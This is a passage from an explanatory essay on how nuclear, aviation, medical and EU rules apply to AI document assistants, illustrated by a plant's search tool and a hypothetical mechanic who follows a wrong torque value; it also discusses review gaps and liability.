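Nuclear Engineering International reports that the researchers started with the guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, they considered whether someone could use AI in the work it covers, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave enough help in judging the result. They found possible gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. Six of these could affect an assistant, while the other two, on the first tests of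 a new plant and on conditions in the control room, have little to do with documents.

| Category of gap | Possible example with a document assistant |
|---|---|
| Actions that a guide implies a person will take | The software looks up and records a value that a technician used to record |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The model drafts the report of a routine valve test |
| Special computations | The model calculates a new torque from the gasket's properties |
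| Software for safety-related applications | The plant connects the assistant to equipment that protects the reactor |
| Radiation safety | The model writes reports that a guide reserves for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Mechanics learn to use the assistant but get less practice with manual search |

The examples in the table are invented, but the study did consider language models for radiation safety, describing digital advisers that could track regulations, recommend actions and write reports. The guides imply that only certified professionals may do some of this work. Most NRC regulations, by contrast, require an action without specifying whether a person or a machine does it.

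The Markup reports that the study found fewer than 100 gaps and "no practical AI standards" from outside bodies that could help to fill them. The number of gaps does not measure the risk, because the study looked for conflicts between AI and the guides. A mechanic who trusts a wrong summary creates no such conflict, since the guides are already written on the assumption that the mechanic works from the procedure. Rules with no gaps could therefore still fail to prevent this error.

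Existing standards cover broad aims such as ethics and transparency, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and it is hard to derive practical guidance from them. A plant therefore can't buy an assistant certified to meet a recognised standard for, say, omitted warnings. The study suggested that such a standard might require a system to detect inputs that differ greatly from those its developers used, recognise abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The mechanic's assistant, for example, would have to decline to answer questions about an unfamiliar combination of valve and gasket.

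### What followed the study

Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (February 2025) reported that the NRC was considering more specific requirements for AI, but Matt Dennis, the agency's senior data scientist, called the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt". By September, his working group preferred guidance to new regulations.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists nine options the group discussed. The five it preferred were all documents that explain how to apply existing rules, from an internal desk guide for staff to a regulatory guide on AI in general. Writing new regulations was among the four least preferred options. So was changing nothing, which means the group did not consider the existing rules enough by themselves. Relying on outside AI standards also ranked low, consistent with the study's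 finding that none was practical.

Dennis argues that without guidance, both the company applying for approval and the official evaluating the application have difficulty judging whether it is complete. The Southwest Research Institute had recommended guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and checking computations. Guidance on rare events would be relevant to a document assistant if it addressed leaks and other unusual conditions that routine test questions do not cover.

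In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), the NRC and two national laboratories describe a mock submission of an AI safety application and a process for evaluating it. According to the agendas, the application used machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, and the team presented a draft report in March 2026. The exercise should help a company that wants approval for such a system, but it is less useful for a search tool, which a plant may introduce without submitting anything.

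Foreign regulators have not filled the gap. The NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published shared principles for AI, but state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). A plant can draw ideas from it but cannot use it to prove compliance. The NRC is developing a method with France and Germany for evaluating language software that regulators themselves use, for instance to classify reports of plant events. Plants with similar tools may be able to use the method.

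### What Diablo Canyon's safety committee concluded

A tool that needs no application may get little outside review. Lauderdale told The Markup that Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily and had no "official relationship" with it. PG&E's Maureen Zawalick met the agency's AI working group around December 2024 but, as of April 2025, had not discussed AI rules with the agency further.

Diablo Canyon's Independent Safety Committee also reviews the plant, but its lawyer, Bob Rathie, told The Markup that the committee learned of the agreement with Atomic Canyon from media reports. After two fact-finding visits, the committee called the plant's use of AI "positive" and had no safety concerns at that time.

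These visits took place before Neutron could search the plant's own procedures, so they could not have shown how well it handled a superseded torque value. The committee's consultant saw a demonstration a year later and also found no significant concern. KCBX reports that he still advised the committee to monitor PG&E's plans because the technology could affect the safety of operations.

The committee's interest is useful, and most plants have nothing similar. But the published accounts describe meetings and demonstrations, not a test with known errors. The review would be stronger if the committee chose 300 questions, including some about revised procedures, and compared the answers with the controlled documents. The committee can only recommend such a test. It also should not have to learn from the news that there is something to review.

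### Approved data in aircraft maintenance

Aircraft mechanics have a similar duty to work from approved documents. In the United States, section 43.13 of the federal aviation regulations requires them to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or airworthiness instructions, or other methods that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. A generated summary is none of these. A technician who followed the incomplete antenna procedure from Ha and colleagues' Cessna test would not have used the manual's method, even if the tool had cited the manual.

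Part-145 rules require European repair organisations to hold and use current maintenance data. Their work cards must either copy the data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual. A model's paraphrase would probably satisfy neither condition. An exact copy of the whole step, or a link to it, fits the rule much better.

Neither authority has removed this duty for users of AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) mainly concerns AI in aircraft and their operation. The agency plans to introduce AI in steps, use existing safety requirements where it can, and treat AI as a tool for which people remain responsible. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three groups: systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person as a team, and systems that act more independently. A document assistant would fall into the first group,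 but a tool that planned repairs and filled in work cards might not. The European agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

### The right to check a medical recommendation

In US medicine, whether a professional can check the source helps determine whether software is a regulated device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

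- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To meet the last condition, suppliers should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses and how it reaches a recommendation. Users also need to know about missing data and other limits. The FDA treats urgent decisions differently, because a doctor who has to act at once may have no time to review anything.

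Displaying the source therefore has a legal role in medicine that it lacks in a US nuclear plant. If a similar test applied to the mechanic's assistant, an answer shown beside page 12 of revision 8 would have a good chance of passing. An answer of "70 newton metres" alone would fail, and so would a leak diagnosis that didn't explain how the model chose among the possible causes.

A significant weakness of the FDA's test is that a product can pass even if hardly anyone opens the sources, because the test concerns what the software allows professionals to do, not what they actually do. In the 2025 trial, flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians who were free to check it. The test is a good minimum standard for screen design, but it cannot replace measuring how many errors users catch.

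### When the EU AI Act applies

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For electricity supply, this class covers AI that its supplier intends as a safety component in managing and operating the infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.

A tool that finds procedures for a European power plant would usually fall outside this definition, because its purpose is to retrieve documents. An assistant that told operators how to respond to a leak, and that the plant relied on to prevent harm, would be much more likely to fall within it. The Act also has exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. Whether a tool is covered depends heavily on the purpose that the supplier states in its instructions and advertising. But a plant that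 gives a tool a new, high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties, so it would be unwise to turn a search product into a troubleshooting system without legal advice.

The Act originally set earlier deadlines for these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for listed uses such as critical infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Aircraft fall mainly under separate aviation rules.

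Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address the ways an assistant fails more directly than Appendix B does, but a plant whose tool only searches documents may never have to meet them.

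### Who answers for the crushed gasket

Suppose the mechanic reads "85 newton metres", tightens the bolts to that torque and crushes the new gasket. Under US nuclear rules, the mechanic should have worked from revision 8, and the operator was responsible for making sure of it. Under Appendix B, a licence holder may delegate quality-assurance work but keeps the responsibility for it, so PG&E could not pass its duty to Atomic Canyon by contract.

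The supplier's position is less clear. Appendix B requires plants to demand a quality-assurance programme from contractors "to the extent necessary", so one could argue that a search tool needs none. Under eCFR's *Part 50—Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the NRC may also take individual enforcement action against anyone who knowingly provides goods or services for a plant's licensed activities and violates section 50.5, which prohibits deliberate misconduct. That would cover a supplier that knowingly falsified its test results, but not one whose model made a mistake without any deliberate misconduct by the supplier.

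Rules are stricter for suppliers of safety-related analysis. In the rules on reporting defects during plant construction, a "basic component" includes safety-related design, analysis and consulting services connected with the hardware, whoever performs them. Opening revision 8 involves no analysis, but if a tool diagnoses the leak and recommends a new torque, it looks more like a consulting engineer, and its supplier would find it harder to argue that it sells only software.

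Compensation is a separate question from regulatory blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person could claim against the maker of a defective assistant. The operator could not recover the cost of the gasket under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes. It also excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. For ordinary damage to equipment, the contract between the plant and the supplier will probably matter most.

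The case for relying on existing duties is fairly strong. They are clear, apply to any technology, and give the mechanic the simple rule of opening the current procedure. If a wrong summary were a valid excuse, staff would have less reason to check. A detailed rule about language models might be out of date within a year, while the duty to use revision 8 would still make sense.

The objection to these duties is that they blame the person least able to prevent the error. The mechanic did not choose the model, label the revisions or set the checker's threshold. Guerra and Khlaaf's warning about reviewers who trust plausible text also applies to the mechanic, and telling people to verify every instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment. A full review can take nearly all the time the assistant saves, so a plant manager who counts on the whole saving is in effect assuming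 that the mechanic will skip most of the review. After an accident, the manager can still cite the written rule that requires it.

A fairer approach is to ask who could have prevented each cause of the error.

| Cause | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Revision 7 was still marked as current | The operator, which controls the documents |
| The model dropped "for the new gasket only" | The supplier, and the operator if it never tested for missing conditions |
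| A new version of the model changed the answer without notice | The supplier |
| The schedule left no time to open the procedure | The operator |
| The mechanic had the link and enough time but did not open it | The mechanic |

Existing duties establish which document the mechanic must use, but not how accurate the assistant must be, how much time the plant must allow for review, or when a supplier must report a fault. State senator Scott Wiener, who welcomed Neutron's current use, told The Markup that government needs more capacity to set standards for AI in places like nuclear plants.

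Until regulators settle these points, an operator can cover some of them in its contract with the supplier. The contract could require the supplier to disclose error rates, announce model changes, report faults found at other plants and help investigate wrong answers. The operator also needs to keep the logs, which may be the mechanic's only proof of what the screen showed.
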